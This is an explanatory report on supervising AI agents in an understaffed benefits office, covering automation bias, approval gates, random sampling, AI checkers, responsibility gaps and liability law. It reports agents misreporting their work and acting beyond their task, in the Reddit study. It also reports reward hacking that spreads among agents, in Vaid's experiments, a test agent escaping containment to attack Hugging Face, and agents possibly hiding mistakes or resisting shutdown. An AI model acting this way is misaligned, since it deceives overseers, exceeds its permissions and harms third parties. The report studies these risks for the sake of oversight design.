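Suppose a benefits office is short of caseworkers and lets an agent handle routine files. In an eight-hour day, the agent takes 400 actions, such as correcting addresses, sending letters, and starting or stopping payments. One experienced caseworker supervises it. Checking an action properly takes six minutes, because the supervisor has to open the file, read the evidence and decide what should have happened. The supervisor can therefore check only 80 actions a day, or one in five.

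Checking all 400 actions properly would take 40 hours, a full day's work for five caseworkers. This would still save labour if each action took a caseworker ten minutes to do from scratch, because the office would then need more than eight caseworkers without the agent. But an office with only one caseworker to spare can't make use of that saving.

| Arrangement | Skilled time a day | What it can catch | How it fails | Work it suits |
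|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 40 hours for real checks | Any error a careful reader would see, before it does harm | Reviewers hurry, tire and defer to the agent | A few irreversible actions, including ones that are hard to verify |
| Approve chosen steps | 4 hours, if 40 actions need approval | Errors in those steps, before they do harm | The list omits a dangerous step, or the agent gets round it | Mostly reversible work with some irreversible steps |
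| Check a sample afterwards | 4 hours for 40 actions | Frequent or repeated errors | Most single errors go unseen, and the rest come to light late | Large numbers of reversible actions |
| Have another AI check | Little per action, plus human checks on the checker | Errors the checker recognises, in any action | Both AIs make the same mistake | Work that is easy to verify, or a first screen for other work |

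### Approving every action

With 72 seconds for each action, the supervisor will probably accept most of what the agent proposes. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated advice even when it is wrong, also affects people who have more time and training.

In the best-known recent experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms each. The radiologists rated every scan on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, and saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

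| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists still gave the correct rating in five or six of the 12 cases with wrong suggestions on average, while inexperienced radiologists did so in only two or three.

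These figures don't carry over directly to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls the experiment the clearest estimate of automation bias in medicine but notes that the AI system was simulated. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also very high. Rarer errors might make readers more trusting or, once they noticed one, more suspicious. The experiment compared correct advice with wrong advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping readers.

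A smaller experiment from 2025, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. In some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only seven with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers. Each group had so few readers that this is weak evidence that experts are immune. But both experiments suggest that experience protects against wrong advice, and a short-staffed employer lacks experienced people.

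Repetition makes deference to agents worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying attention to them. The paper argues its position from earlier research and reports no new experiment. In one of the studies it draws on, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

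One remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. This prevents the agent's answer from influencing theirs, but it takes as long as doing the work. At ten minutes each, the supervisor could review only 48 actions a day. Full prior review therefore makes most sense for a small number of serious decisions, or for a short period while a new agent's error rate is unknown, as in the first phase of Utah's prescription pilots.

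### Choosing which steps need approval

If the supervisor can't approve every action, the office has to choose which ones wait for approval. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that the agent should pause just before a consequential step that is hard to reverse. Requiring approval for every click defeats the purpose of delegating, and approval comes too late once the agent has made a payment or sent a message. The request should also state exactly what will change and for whom, because a vague "shall I proceed?" leaves the supervisor to find the evidence.

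If the agent in the benefits office gets an address wrong, it can correct it, but it can't unsend a letter that refuses a claim. A stopped payment can be restored, but the claimant may miss the rent first. Suppose the office requires the supervisor to approve refusals and stopped payments, which make up 40 of the day's 400 actions. Those approvals take four hours.

A buyer may struggle to find out whether a product supports this. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public sources about agents and recorded which controls each one described clearly. Forty-six of the sources were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documents and governance frameworks.

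| Control | Sources that described it clearly, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| A pause placed before consequential actions | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for affected people to challenge an action | 1 |

Another 40 sources mentioned pauses or human review without making the arrangement clear. One person did most of the coding, and the researchers chose sources for their technical detail rather than at random. Developers may also have controls they don't describe publicly. The audit therefore can't show how many agents lack these controls, but it suggests that an employer should ask the vendor about them before buying.

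Approval at chosen steps also fails if the agent doesn't stop at them. *Babysitting AI Agents* analysed 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 4,367 that described an agent failing its user in how it carried out a task. These posts contained 6,623 failures. In 7.5% of the failures the agent did work outside its task, in 4.2% it took a consequential step without asking, and in 10.3% it misreported what it had done. One agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user found that it had left one unchanged. People post about unusual and annoying experiences, so these percentages describe complaints and don't measure how often agents fail.

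The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five of the study's 23 kinds of failure. Users tended to think that the more severe kinds were also harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 (−1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites). They rated bypassing a security control as the most severe, at an average of 4.24 out of 5. Almost half of the ratings came from people who had never experienced the failure they were rating, and those people tended to rate failures as more serious and harder to notice. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect unfamiliarity. Even so, the survey gives little reason to trust supervisors to spot the worst failures unaided.

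Users most often proposed changing the agent's instructions (36% of their suggestions), but in 13% of the failures on Reddit the agent had ignored an explicit instruction. For the 40 risky actions, the office would do better to restrict the agent's permissions, so that the payment system blocks the agent from stopping a payment until the supervisor approves the stop. The supervisor should also open the file itself instead of relying on the agent's summary.

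### Why some checks should be random

The supervisor has four hours left after the 40 approvals, enough to check 40 of the other 360 actions once they have taken effect. Suppose the agent gets 10% of the risky actions wrong and 2.5% of the rest. It then makes four errors among the 40 risky actions and nine among the other 360, or 13 in all. Assume for now that a full check always finds any error.

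If the supervisor checked 80 of the 400 actions at random, they would find an average of 2.6 errors a day. If they check all 40 risky actions and a random 40 of the others, they find five, four of them before they do harm. A supervisor who spent 72 seconds on each of the 400 actions would have to spot 38% of the errors to find as many.

If the office instead ranked all 400 actions by risk and checked only the top 80, nobody would look at the other 320, and the office couldn't find out if its ranking was wrong. For example, address corrections might look harmless but sometimes send a claimant's private letters to a violent former partner. Random checks give every ordinary action the same chance of inspection, so they can reveal a danger that nobody thought to list. They also make it harder for an agent to behave well only where someone is checking, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues raise.

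Random checks also measure the error rate. Over 20 working days, the supervisor checks 800 ordinary actions and finds about 20 errors if the error rate is 2.5%. Checks on risky actions can't measure this rate, because those actions are not typical.

Sampling, as used in the last phase of Utah's pilots, is much worse at finding individual errors. If the agent makes a particular mistake once a day, the mistake will have affected about nine claimants, on average, by the time the supervisor finds it. Whenever a check reveals a fault, the office can reduce the damage by searching the records for every other action with the same fault. This works well for wrong addresses, but it can't replace approval where the harm is immediate.

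### Keeping the supervisor alert and skilled

Supervisors miss some errors, and an office can estimate how many by planting known ones. Suppose a supervisor catches seven of ten planted errors over several weeks and also finds 14 real ones. If the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, the checked files probably contained about 20 real errors, and the supervisor missed six. The office must keep planted errors from taking effect, because a test that stopped someone's benefits would be worse than many of the mistakes it is meant to find.

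Other signs are harder to interpret. If a supervisor disagrees with the agent less often over time, the supervisor may be losing concentration or the agent may be getting better. Planted errors can help tell these apart. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge staff.

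Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that supervising an agent wears down the skills needed to supervise it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation". A machine takes over the routine work, so its operator gets less practice but still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong. The evidence that AI agents have this effect is still early and relies partly on users' own reports. One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to read, whereas an agent takes actions that its user has to follow and authorise as they happen. This difference explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

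The proposed remedies, such as enforced breaks, rotation and regular work without AI, are sensible but take time. If the supervisor spends a tenth of the day on breaks and a tenth on unassisted casework, they can make 64 checks instead of 80. If four of those checks are on planted errors, the supervisor checks 60 of the agent's 400 real actions, or 15%. A manager with a growing queue will be tempted to cut the breaks and unassisted casework first, because the harm from cutting them takes longer to appear.

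### When another AI does the checking

Another AI could read all 400 actions and might find many errors at little cost, but it might also make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the agent makes 100 errors over several weeks and the checker misses 10% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise them all, ten get through. But if 40 of the errors come from a rule that both AIs misread, the checker misses those 40 and six of the other 60, so 46 get through.

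Checking with a different model may help, but not if that model works from the same faulty summary. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a checker's independence depends on its evidence as well as its model. They want developers to state who or what does the checking, what evidence it uses, how that differs from the agent's evidence and what happens when a check fails. In the benefits office, a checker could compare a new address with the original tenancy agreement instead of the agent's notes. For claims that depend on judgement, it could at least flag doubtful cases for the supervisor. The supervisor's random sample should still include actions that the checker passed, so that the supervisor can find out what it misses.

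Even checks that work well can fail to keep a team of agents honest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. They were told not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not do the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test.

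When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents who had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission before the next agent saw it, and approved only one of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated.

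Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and that even a rejected one shows other agents a method that works. Hiding rejected work from other agents is an obvious precaution, but Vaid has not yet tested it. Late correction was only partly effective. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, 68% of agents still copied it, down from 96%. Warnings from an honest agent also worked best early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if it had marked the cheat as accepted. A team of agents therefore needs checks before work enters the shared record, as well as a review at the end of the month.

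These results may not hold for other kinds of work. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the agents used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second. The reviewer's near-perfect record of catching cheats also doesn't show how much honest work it would have rejected. Still, agents in a benefits office could share case notes, and a shortcut such as closing a file without reading its attachments might spread through those notes in the same way.

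### A delegation framework in a short-staffed office

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, offers a more general way to decide what to delegate and how closely to supervise it. It treats delegation as a series of decisions that transfer authority and responsibility along with the task. Its framework has five requirements, some of which the benefits office could meet more easily than others.

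| Requirement | Meaning | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic assessment | Keep judging whether the agent is fit for the task | Possible, using results from the daily checks |
| Adaptive execution | Change the plan or switch to another agent or person if performance falls | Difficult, because no caseworkers are free |
| Structural transparency | Keep records that allow someone to trace a failure | Software can keep them, but someone has to read them |
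| Scalable market coordination | Find suitable agents and people through a market | Useful for hiring outside checkers, if there are any |
| Systemic resilience | Limit permissions and avoid depending on one system | Limits are cheap, but a real backup is expensive |

The framework is weakest for a short-staffed team where it relies on spare capacity. The office could keep a second agent in reserve, but that agent may fail on the same cases as the first.

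Its most useful rule is *contract-first decomposition*, which means delegating a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and otherwise splitting it until someone can verify each part. The office can check an address against a document, but it can't check a decision about whether someone is too ill to work that way. A caseworker could give the agent smaller questions, such as whether a doctor signed the letter and which dates it covers. The rule implies that a caseworker should still make the judgement about the person's health. This saves less labour than delegating the whole decision, but the office finds that out before any claimant is harmed.

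The framework also uses the idea of *span of control*, the number of workers one manager can supervise well. In the example, one supervisor is enough for one agent. A second agent would add another 40 risky actions, and approving all 80 would fill the day, leaving no time for random checks. With a third, the supervisor would not have time to approve them all. Because agents are cheap to add, the office should base this limit on the supervisor's hours, not its software budget.

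Tomašev and colleagues recommend asking for more human attention only when a task is uncertain or important, to avoid fatigue from constant alerts. They also suggest giving people some tasks that an agent could do, so that they keep their skills. Their paper proposes a framework but does not test it in a workplace. Much of the paper concerns future markets in which agents hire other agents and prove their work with cryptography, which a benefits office has little need for.

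### What an audit needs

The supervisor's checks catch errors in the agent's work. An audit also has to find out whether the supervisor is catching those errors and whether the office chose the right actions to check. Anyone who configured the agent, approved its actions or gains from its continued use is therefore a poor choice of auditor. The vendor and any manager whose targets depend on a shorter queue both have an interest in a favourable audit.

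The auditor needs complete records. Shi and DiFranzo recommend linking each action to the request that led to it, the permission and policy behind it, the data the agent used and any later check. The records should also show which version of the model was running and when a person overrode it. Mitchell and colleagues advise comparing the agent's summaries with the raw logs. Omissions matter as much as mistakes. The IRS left several tools off its list of AI uses, so an auditor sampling from that list could not have picked them. But detailed logs contain private information about claimants and staff, so the office should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

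Records alone may not reveal the harm. A log may show that the agent sent a letter but not that the claimant had moved, so an auditor needs access to some of the people affected as well as to files, staff and the system itself. Claimants often know about a mistake before anyone in the office does. Shi and DiFranzo want them to have a reference number for the action and a way to get someone to review it, even if they never used the agent themselves. Complaints are easy to collect, but they are biased evidence because people who receive too much money are less likely to complain.

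Competence is the hardest requirement to meet during a shortage, since the auditor has to understand benefits rules as well as software. But an audit takes far fewer hours than daily supervision. Over six months, or about 125 working days, the agent takes 50,000 actions. An auditor could check 300 of them at random in 30 hours. If all 300 were correct, the office could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, or fewer than 500 wrong actions. Several small offices could share one expert for this work even if none of them could recruit one full-time.

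The office also has to be able to stop the agent's work if an audit finds a serious fault, which it can't easily do if nobody is available to take over. At ten minutes per action, taking back all 400 daily actions would require more than eight caseworkers. Taking back only the 40 risky ones would require less than seven hours a day, which the supervisor could just about manage by temporarily giving up the other checks. Before delegating the work, the office should decide what error rate will trigger a pause, who can order it and who will do the work in the meantime.

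### What the EU's AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this supervision a legal duty for *high-risk* systems. These include AI used in employment, education and access to essential services, so the benefits office's agent could well be one of them. Article 14 requires such systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the results, and override or interrupt the system. The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that Article 26 also requires *deployers*, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

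These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

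A short-staffed employer could probably meet these duties if it lacked only time. The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, but a person doesn't have to approve every action. It sets a minimum number of people only for certain biometric identifications, which two people must normally confirm separately. The benefits office would have a reasonable case if its supervisor approved the risky actions, checked others at random and could stop the agent. Its case would be much weaker if it named the supervisor as approver of all 400 actions, because 72 seconds is not enough time to judge each one. Regulators have not yet shown how strictly they will interpret "effectively". An employer that can't provide enough oversight can still comply by delegating less.

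An employer that lacks expertise would have to train a competent overseer, hire one from outside or do without the system, because Articles 14 and 26 contain no exception for organisations that cannot find one. Warning the overseer about automation bias is not enough. The very experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment were still wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong, and nothing in the results suggests that a warning would have prevented those errors. DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse the cases in which people override the system. Together with planted errors, those records would give an employer some evidence that its overseer can disagree with the agent when the agent is wrong.

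## Who is responsible when a delegated task goes wrong

Even a competent overseer misses some errors. Suppose the benefits office's agent wrongly stops a payment, and the claimant falls behind on the rent and loses the flat. *Moral responsibility* concerns who, if anyone, deserves blame or owes the claimant an explanation. It can easily differ from accountability within the office and from legal liability. The manager who gave one supervisor too many files may deserve the blame, even if the office reprimands the supervisor and the claimant receives no compensation.

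### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is justly responsible. The argument runs as follows.

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. The manual describes how the machine will behave, so the operator is responsible when it behaves that way, and the manufacturer when it does not.
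3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Experts often cannot supervise the machine either, because it is too fast, has information they lack or would cost too much to watch.
5. Neither party therefore has enough control to be justly responsible for what the machine does.

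Matthias also thought that society would not give up such machines, so the gap would keep widening. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. In a footnote, he rejected the idea of having an expert confirm each diagnosis, because if every machine could have its own expert, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". The clinic with 50 unanswered requests a day has the same problem, since it lacks the staff to check everything an agent does.

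The argument is weakest where it treats uncertainty about individual cases as a lack of control. A clinic that knows its agent gets 1% of renewals wrong cannot predict which patients will suffer, but it can decide whether to accept that error rate. Matthias replies that knowing the error rate does not guarantee against errors or determine who is responsible for one. But people are often held responsible for risks even when they could not have known who would be harmed. A haulage firm that skips brake checks can be responsible for a crash without knowing in advance which lorry would be involved. The responsibility gap is more plausible where nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm that occurred.

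*The Start Button Problem* (2025) places control earlier, at the moment of activation. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon could have left it off, and so can still be blamed if it kills the wrong person. By the same reasoning, the manager who put the agent to work in the benefits office is responsible for the stopped payment. This reasoning works well for a manager who had a real choice, but less well for a caseworker whose employer requires the agent. It also doesn't settle how much blame the manager deserves, because it applies equally to someone who tested the agent for six months and someone who never tested it.

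Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) separates blame from the duty to give an answer. He starts with a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not at fault, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against owes the victims an answer, even if they did everything right. The answer may be just an apology and an account of the precautions they took.

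With AI, many people meet that test, including the engineers, the testers and the managers who chose the system. Kiener argues that each owes a full answer, because responsibility does not shrink when more people share it. He sees an abundance of responsibility where Matthias saw a gap, though he admits that his argument is an inference to the best explanation, not a conclusive proof. In practice, if ten people owe the claimant an answer, each can wait for the other nine. An employer can avoid this by deciding in advance who will speak to the people affected.

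In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) suggests that some responsibility gaps may be welcome, because some choices are a heavy burden to make. A nurse with one appointment left and two sick patients might be glad to let software choose. But the nurse faces that choice only because someone decided how many appointments to fund, and that person should still have to defend the funding decision.

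### Blame for the nearest person

In practice, blame does not always go to whoever had control. Elish (2019) studied accidents in highly automated systems, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. She found that officials and the press tended to blame the operators on the spot, who had limited knowledge and control, and to draw attention away from the automation and the people behind it. She calls such an operator a *moral crumple zone*, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. A few case studies can't show how often this happens, and some of the operators did make mistakes, but a short-staffed employer can easily create the same risk.

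Suppose the benefits office requires its one supervisor to approve all 400 of the agent's daily actions, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If the supervisor catches five of the day's 13 errors, eight go through, or 160 in 20 working days, all with the supervisor's recorded approval. When one of them causes a claimant to lose a flat, an investigator will find the evidence of the mistake next to the approval in the file. The supervisor will look careless, because a proper check would have caught the error. The investigator will see the real cause only by looking at the whole day's workload, which would have taken one person 40 hours to check properly.

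The supervisor is in what *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes as a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which an operator has a duty but not enough authority to carry it out. The model measures how much of the outcome depends on the person and how much on the machine. By this measure, a supervisor who approves whatever the agent proposes has a share of zero, even if their job description makes them responsible. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which applies the model to a control-room worker, warns that adding a person to the process does not guarantee meaningful control.

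This measure can't replace a judgement about blame. A supervisor who had plenty of time but never opened a file would also score zero, and would deserve the reprimand. To tell neglect from overload, the office needs to record how many cases each reviewer had and how long each check should take. It also needs to let reviewers refuse cases they have no time to check.

### Why sanctions do not restrain an agent

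Employers trust people with authority partly because those people have something to lose. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives the example of a failed physics simulation. A scientist could make it finish by loosening an accuracy check, but knows that colleagues may find out and that this could damage a career, so the risk affects the decision. An AI agent can take the same shortcut, and it has no career, licence or liberty to lose. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off afterwards, but the penalty falls on the organisation using it.

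DeBardeleben distinguishes accountability from *alignment*, which means training a model to behave as people intend. Good training makes a shortcut less likely, but it can't substitute for accountability, which determines what happens to someone who takes one. Holding the company liable also does not deter the agent at the moment it acts.

One objection is that nobody expects an autopilot to fear punishment, because the law holds airlines and manufacturers responsible. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but argues that a company's liability prevents harm only if it leads the company to adopt controls that apply before the agent acts, such as narrow permissions and independent approval. Developers might also try to build agents that care about penalties, but this could make supervision harder, because an agent that wanted to stay in operation could have a reason to hide its mistakes or resist a shutdown.

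The asymmetry matters most for deliberate shortcuts. Fear of dismissal does little to stop a tired caseworker misreading a date, and a careful agent might misread fewer dates. Sanctions also influence people only where they have a choice, so threatening the supervisor who has 400 files will not give them the missing 32 hours. But the asymmetry does affect the argument from labour shortage, because an office that replaces eight caseworkers with an agent and one supervisor has seven fewer people who could refuse to take a shortcut.

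### When firms call agents employees

Some firms give agents names, job titles and a place on the organisational chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation already listed agents on its chart. The researchers then tested whether calling an agent an employee changes how managers review its work. Managers had 20 minutes to find errors in five documents, which were the same in every group. Some read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and others that a human employee called Alex had.

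Across the 813 managers in the analysis, the label made no significant difference to any main outcome. Effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already listed agents on their organisation charts.

| Managers with agents on the chart | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review | 50% | 72% |
| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | 42% |
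| Share they gave the AI system | 19% | 27% |

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that managers were "passing the buck". But some of the extra requests were sensible, because the experiment paid managers for requesting another review when they had caught fewer than half of the errors and charged them for unnecessary requests. In an office with only one qualified reviewer, though, there may be nobody else to ask for a second opinion.

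The findings come from a preliminary draft and a small subgroup. If 23% of the 813 managers had agents on their charts, the subgroup was about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. Their firms also tended to be larger and keener on AI, although the researchers found that size, industry and AI use did not explain the pattern. BCG, a consulting firm that employs several of the researchers, reports an 18% fall in the errors managers caught in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), but does not mention that the effect was limited to this subgroup.

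In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026), Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. This would stop managers from blaming software that nobody can discipline. But the owner also needs the power to limit the agent's workload and to switch it off, because otherwise the employer has only appointed someone to take the blame.

### Whom an injured person can sue

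The law has not made AI systems responsible for their own actions, so an injured person must claim against a person or an organisation. The legal routes for doing so differ in what the claimant must prove and in what they encourage the defendant to do.

| Party | Usual legal route | What the claimant must prove | Likely effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising professional | Malpractice | Care below the profession's standard, and harm that resulted | More careful review, or deference to the AI for safety's sake |
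| Employer or deploying body | Negligence or misrepresentation | Carelessness by the organisation or one of its employees, and harm or loss | Better staffing and tighter limits, or a token reviewer to point to |
| Developer | Product liability | A defect, and harm that it caused | Better testing and updates, or contracts that shift the risk to users |
| Insurer | The defendant's policy | Usually that the defendant is liable and the policy applies | Lower premiums for safer use, or refusal to cover AI |

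### The supervising professional

American malpractice law holds physicians responsible for their decisions whether or not they used AI, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). The patient must show that the physician owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague, and caused the injury by doing so. Patients usually need an expert witness to establish the standard. A hospital may share the liability, but Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told AJMC that software companies usually have little exposure, which leaves individual practitioners in hospitals to bear the liability.

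Experiments with mock jurors suggest that AI changes how people judge the same mistake. In one, jurors were more likely to find a radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed or a cancer if an AI system had flagged it. They were less likely to side with the patient if they learned how often the system raised false alarms or missed real problems. In a later experiment, jurors were more favourable to a radiologist who had read the scan once without AI and then again with it. Mock jurors don't face a real patient or weeks of evidence, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury, so the results show a tendency at most.

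If radiologists expect jurors to think this way, the safest course for them is to agree with every alarm. That would protect patients when the alarm is right, but it would also send more healthy people for tests and strengthen the deference that Dratsch and colleagues found in their mammogram experiment. Reading each scan twice gives better protection in court and is probably better for the patient, but it takes more time, and a department that bought the software because it was short of staff does not have that time.

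Error rates could help an honest reviewer if the hospital has measured them. ChestLink's "normal" reports were wrong far more often in Denmark than in Oulu, so the Oulu figure would mislead a jury about how far a radiologist in a Danish emergency department should have trusted the software.

### The employer or deploying body

Employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence at work. A patient harmed by a nurse's carelessness therefore needs to prove only that carelessness to claim from the clinic. An AI agent is not legally an employee and cannot itself be negligent. If an agent replaces the nurse, the patient may have to prove that the clinic chose, tested or supervised it carelessly, which is harder for someone outside the clinic to do. The clinic could therefore reduce its liability by removing the nurse from the decision.

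*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows one way to avoid that result. A passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly said that passengers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, and the airline later refused to refund the difference. The passenger claimed for negligent misrepresentation, which required proving that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that the passenger reasonably relied on that information and lost money.

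Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. It also rejected the argument that the passenger should have checked the answer against another page of the site. The tribunal awarded the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees. Its decisions do not bind other courts, and a chatbot that gives wrong information is a simpler case than an agent that makes a medical judgement. But the reasoning gives companies a clear incentive to check what their software tells customers, because they can't shift responsibility to the software.

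Public agencies in the United States face much less liability for wrong answers. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security official had wrongly told a woman she did not qualify for a benefit, so she did not apply. The Supreme Court refused to make the government pay for the months of benefits she had lost. The federal law that lets people sue the government for negligence also excludes claims for misrepresentation. Someone who gets a wrong answer from Social Security's telephone software can appeal a formal decision about their benefits, but will probably have no claim for money lost by relying on the answer. Liability therefore gives these agencies little reason to check their automated answers, so audits and pressure from Congress matter more.

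### The developer

Under product liability law, a manufacturer usually has to pay for harm that its defective product causes, even if it took reasonable care. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the maker of a chatbot to proceed. The European Union has settled the question through its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products that were on the market before then remain under the 1985 directive, which was much less clear about software.

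The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if it doesn't. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Developers remain responsible for defects that come from updates or continued learning under their control. For compensation, these rules answer much of Matthias's argument, because the claimant no longer needs to show that anyone could have predicted the machine's behaviour.

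The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss, so the claimant whose benefits stopped could not use it to recover the missing money. A wrong answer also does not by itself prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts will have to decide whether to compare radiology software with a good radiologist, with similar software, or with the delay the patient would otherwise have faced.

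Europeans must still rely on national law for financial losses and for most claims against the organisation that uses the AI. The European Commission withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this has left and the case for new legislation.

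In the United States, members of Congress have proposed making developers pay for more of the harm their AI systems cause. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and would not override stronger state laws. It was still a discussion draft on 4 December 2026, from two Democrats and one Republican (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Representative Lori Trahan's separate CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Neither is law, and a new Congress takes over in January 2027.

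The SAFE AI Act draft would cover cases like one from July 2026, when an agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to DeBardeleben, the agent took about 17,600 actions over several days without a person directing each step. But OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced hacking, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. Developer liability makes sense here because no professional was reviewing the agent's actions and Hugging Face had no say in the precautions.

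The same rule would less clearly help a patient whose agent renewed the wrong drug. A court would have to decide whether a bad decision within the assigned task counts as an "unintended action", and whether the service's own customer counts as a third party. For now, such a patient would rely mainly on negligence and product liability claims under state law. Even a House draft from June 2026 that would have barred state laws on AI development left those claims intact, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

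### The insurer

Whether an injured person gets paid often depends on an insurer. In most American states, the injured person must first establish that the insured party is liable, so Doctronic's disclaimer mattered even though the company had insurance. A policy helps a patient most when the company is liable but too small to pay.

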